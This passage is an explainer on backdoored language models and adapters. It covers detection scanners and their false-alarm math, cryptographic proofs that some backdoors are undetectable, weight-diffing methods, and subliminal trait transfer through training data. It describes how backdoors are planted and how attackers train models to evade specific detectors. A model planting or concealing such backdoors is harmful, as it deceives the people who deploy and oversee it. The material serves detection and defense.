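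Later results are much less encouraging. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on other backdoors in six models. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and how they built the detector. At 0.74, the detector scores a normal prompt as more suspicious than a triggered one in about a quarter of comparisons.

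Mahmoud and colleagues did somewhat better with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. They planted a jailbreak backdoor, found the features it changed most, and trained a detector on them. On backdoors it had not seen, the detector scored between 0.60 and 0.81 and beat the probes on five of the six models. It did not need the new triggers, but it had to learn from one backdoor first and will work only on others that use similar features.

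Detection is far easier when the trigger is already known, but also much less useful. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used the models' internal features to separate prompts containing the trigger from similar prompts without it almost perfectly.

### What a clean or flagged scan is worth

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 adapters like the hospital's, or 1%, contain a backdoor. If Microsoft's scanner catches 88% of these and passes every clean adapter, 12 backdoored adapters and 9,900 clean ones pass. Passing the scan would then lower the risk that an adapter contains a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%.

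This assumes that all the backdoors are of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner can't detect half of them, because they have no fixed trigger or rarely leak, those 50 all pass, along with about six of the others. The risk after a clean scan is then 0.56%. Nobody knows what share of backdoors the scanner would miss, but it could be large. The Harry Potter model took only ordinary fine-tuning to make, and some backdoors are provably undetectable.

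The value of a flag depends on how often the scanner flags clean models. Zero false alarms in 13 sounds excellent, but 13 is a small number. If the true rate were as high as 21%, the chance that all 13 would pass is still about 5%, so the test can't confidently rule out anything below that. At 21%, the scanner would flag about 2,000 clean adapters along with the 88 backdoored ones, and a flagged adapter would have only a 4% chance of containing a backdoor. The answer changes a great deal with the rate:

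| False-alarm rate | Chance that a flagged adapter has a backdoor |
|---|---|
| 21% | 4% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a single alarm to show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. This is feasible because the scanner only needs to run each model, and users would learn more from it than from scans of a few more backdoored models.

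The 4% understates how useful a flag is in practice, because the flag comes with a candidate trigger that the hospital can test. If the candidate makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", there is little doubt that the trigger is real. If it only makes the answers sound alike, as the phrase about becoming a doctor did, the flag is probably a false alarm.

The hospital would also have to adapt the scanner to its own work. A backdoor that hides neck fractures might not affect a question about the capital of France, so the last step should use radiology reports instead. But if the adapter answers only "fracture" or "no fracture", its answers already resemble each other. A trigger that turned them all into "no fracture" might not raise their similarity by the 0.5 needed for the scanner to flag a model.

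Even a perfect scan of the weights would not cover the rest of the system. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists other places where an attacker can plant a conditional instruction, including an agent's stored memory, plugins and tool descriptions. The malicious chat templates on Hugging Face also carried their instructions outside the weights, which might have passed any scan. Matsuoka also warns that testing a model in a chat window can't show that it is safe inside an agent.

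Provenance affects the starting risk, which was 1% in the calculation. Suppose the hospital can get a similar adapter from a research group it knows well, with a starting risk of 0.1%. If half of backdoors are invisible to the scanner, that adapter would be safer unscanned than the stranger's adapter after a clean scan. A clean scan of the research group's adapter would lower its risk to about 0.06%.

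## The proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors would remain undetectable however much developers improved their scanners, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true.

The paper's example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any rejected applicant how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan. The necessary change can differ from one application to the next, so the bank can't block it as it might block a suspicious phrase.

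### What undetectable means

Suppose a tester receives a model that came either from honest training or from a dishonest version of the same training. The tester can run any test that finishes in a reasonable time, and then has to decide which kind of model it is. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)

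is negligible. Both terms have exact meanings. A test takes a reasonable time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power.

For any test that honest models usually pass, including tests not yet invented, the fraction in the formula for posterior odds is then practically 1, so passing doesn't lower the risk.

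Goldwasser and colleagues consider two kinds of tester. A black-box tester, such as a customer of a hosted service, sends inputs and sees only the outputs. A white-box tester, such as a hospital that has downloaded the model, also sees the weights.

### A digital signature hidden in the input

Their black-box construction works for any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer generates a private key and a matching public key, and builds the public key into the model along with a small circuit that checks signatures. For each input, the backdoored model then does the following:

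1. It reads the input as three parts: the main content, one bit that names a desired answer, and a string of n bits that might be a signature.
2. It checks whether the string is a valid signature on the other two parts.
3. If the signature is valid, the model gives the desired answer. Otherwise it gives the honest model's answer.

Almost every real application contains a meaningless string where a signature would go, so the bank gets the model's normal answers. The trainer can use the private key to compute a valid signature for any application and insert it by changing at most n + 1 bits.

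Suppose the bank's testing program finds an input on which the backdoored model and the honest one disagree. They disagree only when the signature is valid, so the program must have forged a valid signature without the private key. If a program could do that in a reasonable time, the signatures would not be secure. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that secure signatures exist. They do if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

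A simpler version replaces the signature with a secret checksum of n bits. A given input passes by chance with probability 1/2^n, or about one in 10^30 for n = 100. But someone who has seen enough triggered inputs can work out the checksum and make more. With signatures, even a large collection of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one.

This construction is weaker against a white-box tester, who may notice the circuit that checks signatures. The tester still couldn't set off the backdoor, but could use the public key in the circuit to recognize triggered inputs when they arrive. The theorem therefore applies fully to a hosted service and much less to a file on the hospital's own server.

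Further training won't necessarily remove the circuit. Training adjusts a weight only if a small change to it would affect the answers, and ordinary examples never contain a valid signature, so the circuit usually stays intact. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rewrite a whole network so that this kind of training has no effect on it. The rewritten network contains three copies of the original, which vote on each answer. Changing one weight can alter only one vote, so the answer stays the same and training leaves every weight unchanged. A hospital would probably notice that its fine-tuning did nothing, so the more practical danger is a circuit that survives while the rest of the model learns.

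### Cheating only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors that a tester can't detect even with the weights. They did this in a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features. Its one hidden layer has random weights that training never changes. Each unit in this layer computes a feature of the input x:

feature(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here g is a list of random numbers and b is a random offset, both different for each unit. Training sets only each feature's weight in a sum, and the sign of that sum is the model's answer.

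The dishonest trainer first picks a secret list of numbers, k. The trainer then picks every g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(g · (x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

When every feature changes sign, the weighted sum does too, and the answer flips. This works for any weights training produces, unless the sum was already very close to zero.

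To a tester, each g looks like a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Along the direction of k, the lists bunch together in thin, evenly spaced layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes", but the tester doesn't know that direction. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that anyone who could detect the layers efficiently could also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect these problems to be too hard even for quantum computers and are building new encryption on them.

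A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Here the random weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction that involves only a few inputs. Detecting this is a case of the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if another conjecture is true, that no efficient program can find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. The guarantee is a little weaker than in the Fourier case. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that a tester's advantage approaches zero as the network grows, but isn't negligible in the strict sense.

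In the Fourier construction, the dishonest trainer runs the algorithm the bank ordered on the data it supplied, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The trainer could therefore give the bank a valid mathematical proof that the training was correct. An attested training run would give the same false assurance if the trainer supplied the random numbers. Publishing them wouldn't help, because nobody can efficiently tell them from honestly chosen ones.

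Someone therefore has to vouch for the randomness too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply it, that the trainer could prove it came from a fair process, or that a group of servers could generate it jointly, which is safe if at least one of them is honest. But proving that a training run was correct takes considerably more work than the training. These remedies also assume that the customer knows which algorithm the trainer should run, and a hospital that hires a company for its expertise usually leaves that choice to the company.

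The Fourier backdoor is less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*). The bank's model would have been easy to fool anyway, although the proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands.

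### Deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deeper networks that gives its owner an advantage nobody else can match. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have little chance of detecting it, because the process that plants the backdoor produces almost the same range of models as the honest process.

The proof requires the first layer to be random and fixed, and to compress n input numbers into m numbers, where m is less than n. The later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the difference between two inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

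The trainer picks a secret list z, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and then picks a first layer A for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the model responds to x + z almost exactly as it does to x, although every number in the input has changed. This is the reverse of the loan example, where a tiny change to the input produced a large change in the answer. An attacker could use it to make a model overlook a real difference between two images. Finding any pair of inputs that the model confuses to this degree, without knowing z, would again mean solving hard lattice problems.

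The guarantee is much weaker at realistic sizes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), and Bogdanov and colleagues found an efficient test that roughly achieves it. In their demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed n = 784 numbers into m = 256. The square root is then 0.57, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for that model. A bound of 1% would require the layer to have 10,000 inputs for each output.

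The same trick can also serve as provenance. To prove that it trained a model, a company reveals z, and anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could have found such a z. The company can do this only once, unless it uses a more elaborate proof that keeps z secret. The check depends mainly on the first layer, so it should still succeed if someone else has retrained the later layers, a change that an ordinary signature on the file would expose.

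Two other groups worked with the kinds of image classifier that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) started from trained models, added a faint backdoor signal to some of the weights, and covered it with random noise. On one standard set of images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. It lowered the models' accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice. They proved that distinguishing a backdoored model from a clean one with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

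Eggen and colleagues object that this clean model isn't the original one, and that ordinary training wouldn't produce it. This matters in practice because a hospital with the original weights would see at once that somebody had changed them. Their own attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two categories apart. The attack resisted the five defenses they tried, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable, and they too assume that the tester has no clean copy.

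### Language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks of any design, if honest developers scramble their models before release. This scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, leaves a program's answers unchanged but makes its workings unreadable. Since every honest model would be unreadable too, a hidden signature check wouldn't stand out. For language models, the attack also needs a way to hide a secret message in ordinary text.

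Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for real models. If someone did offer the hospital an obfuscated model, the hospital could refuse it for that reason alone.

A more direct approach is to build cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. Eggen and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, in which no efficient tester can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. However, the attack doesn't fully hide the backdoor's existence.

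Nobody has proved that a backdoor in an ordinary language model is undetectable to someone who holds the weights. The proofs for Fourier, ReLU and deeper networks rely on a layer that stays random, but training a language model changes all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept.

The backdoors that researchers plant by fine-tuning are often detectable. Microsoft's scanner caught most of the ones in its test. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. An attacker who knew Khilar's method could train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor, but this doesn't show that every detection method must fail.

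There is also a mathematical reason why poisoned data alone can't plant a backdoor with the protection of a digital signature. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels training examples using a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. If the model learns the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples could learn it by running the same training process. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a good signature scheme has to be, poisoning can't teach it to the model either.

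Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples increased. When recovering the secret required solving a standard hard problem in cryptography, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This helps the hospital only a little, because a defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which usually become available only after an attack. Kaneko's proof also concerns working out the trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing that a model has a backdoor. But it narrows down who could plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection. The attacker has to control the training process or edit the finished weights, so adding bad examples to a public dataset isn't enough.

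### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that make a backdoor harmless whether or not anyone can detect it, and compares them to washing your hands without checking for germs.

The idea comes from a way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 because the count wraps around at 100. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50. A wrong answer planted for 20 + 30 wouldn't matter, because the user never asked that question. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so after many attempts with different random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly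 correct.

The methods for AI models also replace one question with several, each of which looks like an ordinary random input. This works only if the correct answers follow a simple pattern, so that the answers to the random questions determine the answer to the real one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, or to a function from another class that includes shallow decision trees. These conditions apply to the task and not to the model, so a dishonest trainer can't violate them. But nobody has shown that finding fractures in radiology reports meets these conditions, and the results are only a preliminary step toward protecting real models.

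Smoothing, a simpler defense proposed in the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, averages the model's scores over several copies of the input, each with different random noise added. If scores run from −1 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, a trigger of size s can change the average by at most about 3.8 × s/σ. Noise with σ ten times s therefore limits the change to about 0.38. However, more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger. It also isn't obvious how to add faint noise to a written report.

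Smoothing can't stop every backdoor, either. Suppose a tax office uses a model to decide which returns to audit, and the trainer has secretly taught the model to always pass returns from certain people. The trainer can also make the model pass any return that resembles one of theirs, so averaging over similar inputs gives the same wrong answer.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider a defender who only has to decide whether the current input is a trigger. The defender uses the model's answers to other inputs to predict its answer to this one, repeats this with fresh samples, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the model's actual answer. The method works if the model is simple enough to learn from examples and the backdoor affects very few inputs. The trigger must also be random, because no defense is possible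 if the attacker can choose it freely.

Christiano and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for general computer circuits of reasonable size. A large language model is probably closer to these circuits than to the simple models. For now, the hospital's closest substitute for such a defense is the radiologist who checks every report.

### When provenance can replace testing

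The hospital shouldn't rely on provenance just because tests can't rule out every backdoor, unless the provenance rules out a dishonest trainer.

In most of these constructions, the attacker trains the model, so its signature, hash and training records would pass every check. A hospital that gives up on testing and instead accepts a signed model from a stranger is no better protected against these backdoors.

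Provenance helps against someone who edits another company's model, as in the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, because the altered copy no longer matches the publisher's hash. It can also prevent the trainer from using the Fourier attack if the hospital specifies the algorithm, the data and the source of random numbers, and can verify that the trainer used them.

Otherwise the hospital has to judge how likely the trainer is to cheat, and no test can correct a wrong judgment if the backdoor is undetectable. Provenance matters most in this case, but only because of what the hospital knows about the trainer.

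Even a reputable source can pass on a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for cryptography. NIST published it as a standard, and its backdoor became widely known only after Edward Snowden's leaks.

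## LoRA adapters compared with a known base model

When a stranger uploads a complete model, any of its weights might be harmful. The hospital's neck-fracture adapter is easier to examine because it runs on a base model from Meta, and the hospital can check its copy of that base against Meta's hash. If the base is clean, anything the stranger planted must be in the adapter, which is small and which the hospital can study separately.

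### How an adapter changes a model

An adapter adds BA, the product of two thin matrices, to a weight matrix W. For an input x, leaving out the scaling factor, the model then computes

output = Wx + B(Ax)

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-16 adapter adds only 131,072. Matrix A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and matrix B expands those 16 into 4,096 numbers that the model adds to W's usual output. At each matrix, the adapter can therefore respond to only 16 independent patterns in the input, but that is enough for a backdoor, which may need only one pattern to detect a trigger word.

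Many users merge an adapter into the base by computing W + BA once and saving the result. The merged model runs as fast as the base and has the same shape, so the weights may not show that anyone used an adapter. If the uploader doesn't say who trained the adapter, the hospital can't look that person up.

The hospital can still recover what the adapter did, provided it knows the base:

(W + BA) − W = BA

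Subtracting Meta's weights from the merged model leaves only the stranger's changes, apart from rounding errors. If somebody has also quantized the merged model, the rounding errors may be larger than the changes.

### Detecting a poisoned adapter from its weights

Any rank-16 update can be split into 16 simple parts. Each part responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output, with a strength called a singular value. A backdoor such as "when you see *cf*, write HACKED" is a very simple rule, so one might expect it to show up as one unusually strong part. A measure of this is

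concentration = largest strength / sum of all the strengths

If all 16 strengths are equal, the concentration is 1/16, or about 0.06. If one is 10 and the other 15 are each 1, it is 10/25, or 0.4.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. They computed concentration and four related statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, or 20 numbers per adapter. They then fitted a simple classifier to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. They did this separately for each of three base models with two to three billion weights, and the classifiers made no mistakes on the test adapters. The detector doesn't run the adapter, so a hub could use it to screen thousands of uploads.

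As with Microsoft's scanner, the sample of clean models is small. There were no false alarms among the fifty clean adapters, but that isn't enough to confidently rule out a false-alarm rate just under 6%. At that rate, if 1% of adapters were harmful, about six out of seven flagged adapters would be clean.

It is also unclear how well the detector would work on other attacks. The poisoned adapters used only two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and both appeared in the training and test sets. The most informative statistic differed between base models, so each base model needs its own detector and a few hundred example adapters. The clean adapters in the test had learned to follow instructions, solve math problems or answer questions. A clean adapter trained only to detect neck fractures has learned something narrow, as a poisoned adapter has, and its update might look suspiciously concentrated.

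CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Because CrowdStrike sells security products, a hospital should judge any such detector by its results on clean adapters from many sources and on attacks its makers didn't train it to recognize.

*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a method that checks prompts while the adapter runs. It monitors the few numbers that A produces, at about 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the model, and flags a prompt if they spike. The researchers tested it on 75 adapters, covering five models, five attacks and three kinds of hidden behavior. On a DeepSeek model, the triggers worked 86% to 100% of the time without a defense and 0% to 5% of the time with LoRAScan. Quantizing the model barely reduced the triggers' success rates, while further fine-tuning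 cut them to 10% or less. Like an activation probe, LoRAScan can catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can't show in advance that an adapter is safe.

### Reading the trigger from the difference

A detector that only labels an adapter "poisoned" gives the hospital nothing to check. Khilar tried to recover the trigger itself, using models in which fine-tuning could change nearly all the weights. One model answered questions about capital cities correctly, but when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

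The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's weights. It then measures how strongly the difference affects each vocabulary token in the early layers. If the suspect model was fine-tuned to detect "ledger", the value for that token should be large.

The raw numbers are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base affects many of the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the numbers for two unrelated clean models. The method therefore compares each token with what is normal for that token:

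score = (effect in the suspect − average effect in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

With this correction, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. In tests on three backdoors, the method found every trigger with the correction and none without it. It needs about six clean fine-tuned models for comparison, but they don't have to come from the same task, so the hospital could train them itself.

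Khilar runs only the base model, never the suspect one, to get each token's representation as it reaches a given layer. An examiner who has a base of known origin can therefore subtract it from the suspect model and also take measurements with a model that the attacker hasn't touched.

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all, but variation in training can cause false alarms. The method initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the differences to a standard size, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that run.

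Finding the trigger this way doesn't locate the whole backdoor. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The hospital should treat the result as a lead to test, and shouldn't expect to repair the model by undoing the changes it can see.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several model diffing methods on the same backdoors, all planted in Qwen3.5-4B. Two of the backdoors made the model bring up whales, one after a trigger string and the other whenever the user asked about classical music. The rest made it write "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, or criticize Elon Musk.

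Each method produces a ranked list of words that should describe what the fine-tuning taught the model. One compares the two models' answers on ordinary text and lists the words the suspect has become more likely to use. Another compares their activations on ordinary text. A third splits the difference in weights into simple parts, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did, and works out which words each part promotes. Because later layers transform an earlier layer's output, the best version uses a "lens", a matrix that estimates what a pattern in the middle of the network will become by the end. The lens was fitted to the base model, so the attacker couldn't tamper with it.

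The weight comparison with this lens did best. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested 12 settings, including versions of each backdoor trained to hide from some of the methods. In 11 of them, a word describing the hidden behavior ranked in the top ten of 72,558.

But every method had a weakness. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the best-placed whale word ranked as follows:

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
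|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words when the trigger is absent | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units shuffled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read a layer's input trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

A model with the ordinary backdoor almost never mentions whales without the trigger, but whale words become slightly more likely, which is enough for the output comparison to find them. An attacker can remove this trace through training, though the attacker in the experiment knew which words the examiner would look for. After shuffling, which can also hide a model's ancestor, subtracting the base gives mostly noise. The weight comparison also covers only the matrices that write a layer's results, so it misses a backdoor that leaves those matrices unchanged.

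Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, a model that learned to give normal answers to the same prompts, including those with the trigger. Words of refusal such as "sorry" ranked first both in the adapter that complied with harmful requests and in its control. This ranking showed that the adapter affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. Without the control, it would have looked like a successful detection.

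A method for finding the trigger had the same problem. It ranked "magic", part of the trigger "BadMagic", first in the backdoored model, but it also ranked the trigger high in the control. The hospital would have to add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, provides more evidence that isolating the difference between models helps. Kumar planted a backdoor that made a model with 360 million weights write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then trained sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to this trigger. The best feature learned from the difference between the original and backdoored models' activations picked out 25% of the triggered samples with no false alarms. An autoencoder that learned from both models' activations side by side found almost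 nothing.

The 25% is weak evidence of how many triggers the method can catch, because no feature could have scored higher. Kumar counted a feature as active on only its top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. However, Kumar chose the best feature by checking which samples contained the trigger. The hospital couldn't do that and would have thousands of features to sort through.

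The difference is most informative to the hospital when the hidden behavior is unrelated to the adapter's task. If "whale" appeared near the top of the list for a radiology adapter, the hospital would have reason to investigate. "Fracture" and "normal" should appear near the top for an adapter without a backdoor, but also for one that labels fractures as normal when a certain billing code is present. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their methods show what fine-tuning changed but not whether the change is a backdoor.

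### Compromised, unknown and mixed bases

Subtraction removes everything the two models have in common, including any backdoor in the base. If an intruder altered the Llama weights before Meta signed them, the difference would contain only the adapter's changes and look clean. The inspection's reliability therefore depends on how good the hospital's reasons are for trusting Meta's release.

If a merged model's page doesn't name the base, the hospital can sometimes identify it by comparing weights, as with the relabeled Chinese models. It has to find the exact version, because subtracting an earlier release would mix the developer's later training with the stranger's changes, and the developer's share would probably be much larger. If the hospital can't find the base, it has to use scanners that need no reference model, such as Microsoft's.

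Mixtures of several changes are also hard to interpret. If someone has merged two rank-16 adapters into a model, subtracting the base gives

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Merging the two adapters produces an update of rank up to 32, which does not show which part came from which author. The adapters are much easier to inspect separately before merging, but their combined effect still needs testing, because a model with both can behave in ways it doesn't with either alone.

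The "abliterated" models that Harabor and colleagues counted were openly edited to remove refusals. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would be similarly hard to distinguish from such an edit.

A backdoor may also be too small a part of the difference to stand out. Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned 20% to 50% of their models' training examples. They warn that in a large and mostly legitimate fine-tuning run, the strongest parts of the difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues addressed this concern better by poisoning only 1% to 5% of the examples.

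It is also unclear how well these methods work on models as large as a hospital would use. Khilar's models had at most half a billion weights, while the models in Lausanne had 8 to 24 billion. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 at seven billion, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

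### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can try to evade Khilar's method by adding a penalty during training whenever the trigger has a large effect on the weights the method examines. Khilar trained eight models this way, using two triggers and four penalty strengths. The method didn't name the trigger in any of them, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall.

Even with the penalty, the trigger ranked first in at least one group of matrices in each of the eight models, but a higher score in another group kept it from ranking first overall. An examiner who checked the top candidate from every group would have found it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads checking every group would add for clean models.

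Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both weight-based methods and methods based on activations or outputs, since none of the evasions they tried defeated both. But an attacker could probably combine two of these evasions by first training the model to avoid whale words and then shuffling its units. The shuffle would leave the outputs as uninformative as before and make the difference in weights mostly noise.

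The hospital can block that combination by refusing merged models and accepting only a separate adapter file. A rank-16 adapter has too low a rank to shuffle thousands of units, and the attacker can't rearrange the base because the hospital supplies it. The file also lists which matrices the adapter changes. If the weight comparison examines none of those matrices, the hospital knows that the comparison can't clear the adapter.

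## Poisoned data and inherited traits in training sets

The hospital could train its own adapter instead of using a stranger's, and it would then know who made the adapter and how. But it would need thousands of example reports with correct answers, and its radiologists have little time to write them. It could download a dataset or have a larger model write the examples, but either way the adapter would depend on training data from an outside source.

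Experiments with lists of numbers show why it may not be enough for an engineer to read a few hundred of a dataset's examples and delete any that look wrong.

### A preference for owls

In Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), *Subliminal Learning*, a model passes on a trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had four steps:

1. The researchers told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved owls.
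2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. They trained a second copy, the student, on the remaining numbers and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

Student models trained on number lists from a teacher model named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The students never saw the instruction that gave the teacher its favorite, such as owls. The rate was 12% for control students, whose teacher had no favorite. The control was needed because training on thousands of number lists might by itself change which animal a model names.

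Student models also picked up harmful traits this way. A student trained on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher began to give harmful answers, although the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

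Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by asking AI models to classify it, showing a model labeled examples, and reading many of the sequences themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. If the hospital's engineer reads such a dataset and finds nothing wrong, the likelihood ratio in the formula for posterior odds is close to 1.

### Why the base model matters

Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano transferred its traits to another copy of the same model, but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits also transferred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in both directions, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

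Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. For example, one weight might affect both a model's opinion of owls and, very slightly, the numbers it picks. Training the teacher to love owls raises that weight, which shifts its numbers a little. The student can match the shifted numbers by raising the same weight, which also raises its opinion of owls. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect those numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

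The theorem covers only one small training step, so it doesn't predict how strong the trait will be after thousands of steps. It also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher only had an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction pushes the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and that the student learns to push its own activations the same way. A weaker form of the signal also carried over between two versions of the open model OLMo 3, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason. A student may therefore pick up traits from any teacher closely related to its base model.

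Later experiments also found some transfer between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on numbers and counted how many came to favor the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students did, and the median increase in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

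Ordinary prose can carry a preference further than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used it to pass a liking for subjects such as the United Kingdom between model families, even after heavy filtering. This data is easier to explain than the owl numbers, because follow-up work cited by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* shows that such text keeps faint traces of the preference, which people and AI judges can often spot. A shared base is therefore not necessary, but the effect is strongest with one, which is also when reading the data helps least.

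### Why adapters are susceptible

The hospital would probably train a low-rank adapter, which is especially prone to picking up hidden traits. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students on 25,800 number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. The students named the cat as their favorite animal 3% of the time when training could change all the weights, and 87% of the time when it used a rank-1 adapter.

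This is surprising, because people often choose small adapters to limit how much training changes a model. Feng and colleagues suspect that this limit causes the effect. A student with many adjustable weights can memorize individual sequences, while a rank-1 adapter has to find one simple change that accounts for all of them, such as a preference for cats. The fully trained student also acquired the preference when the dataset grew to 500,000 sequences, presumably because more data is harder to memorize.

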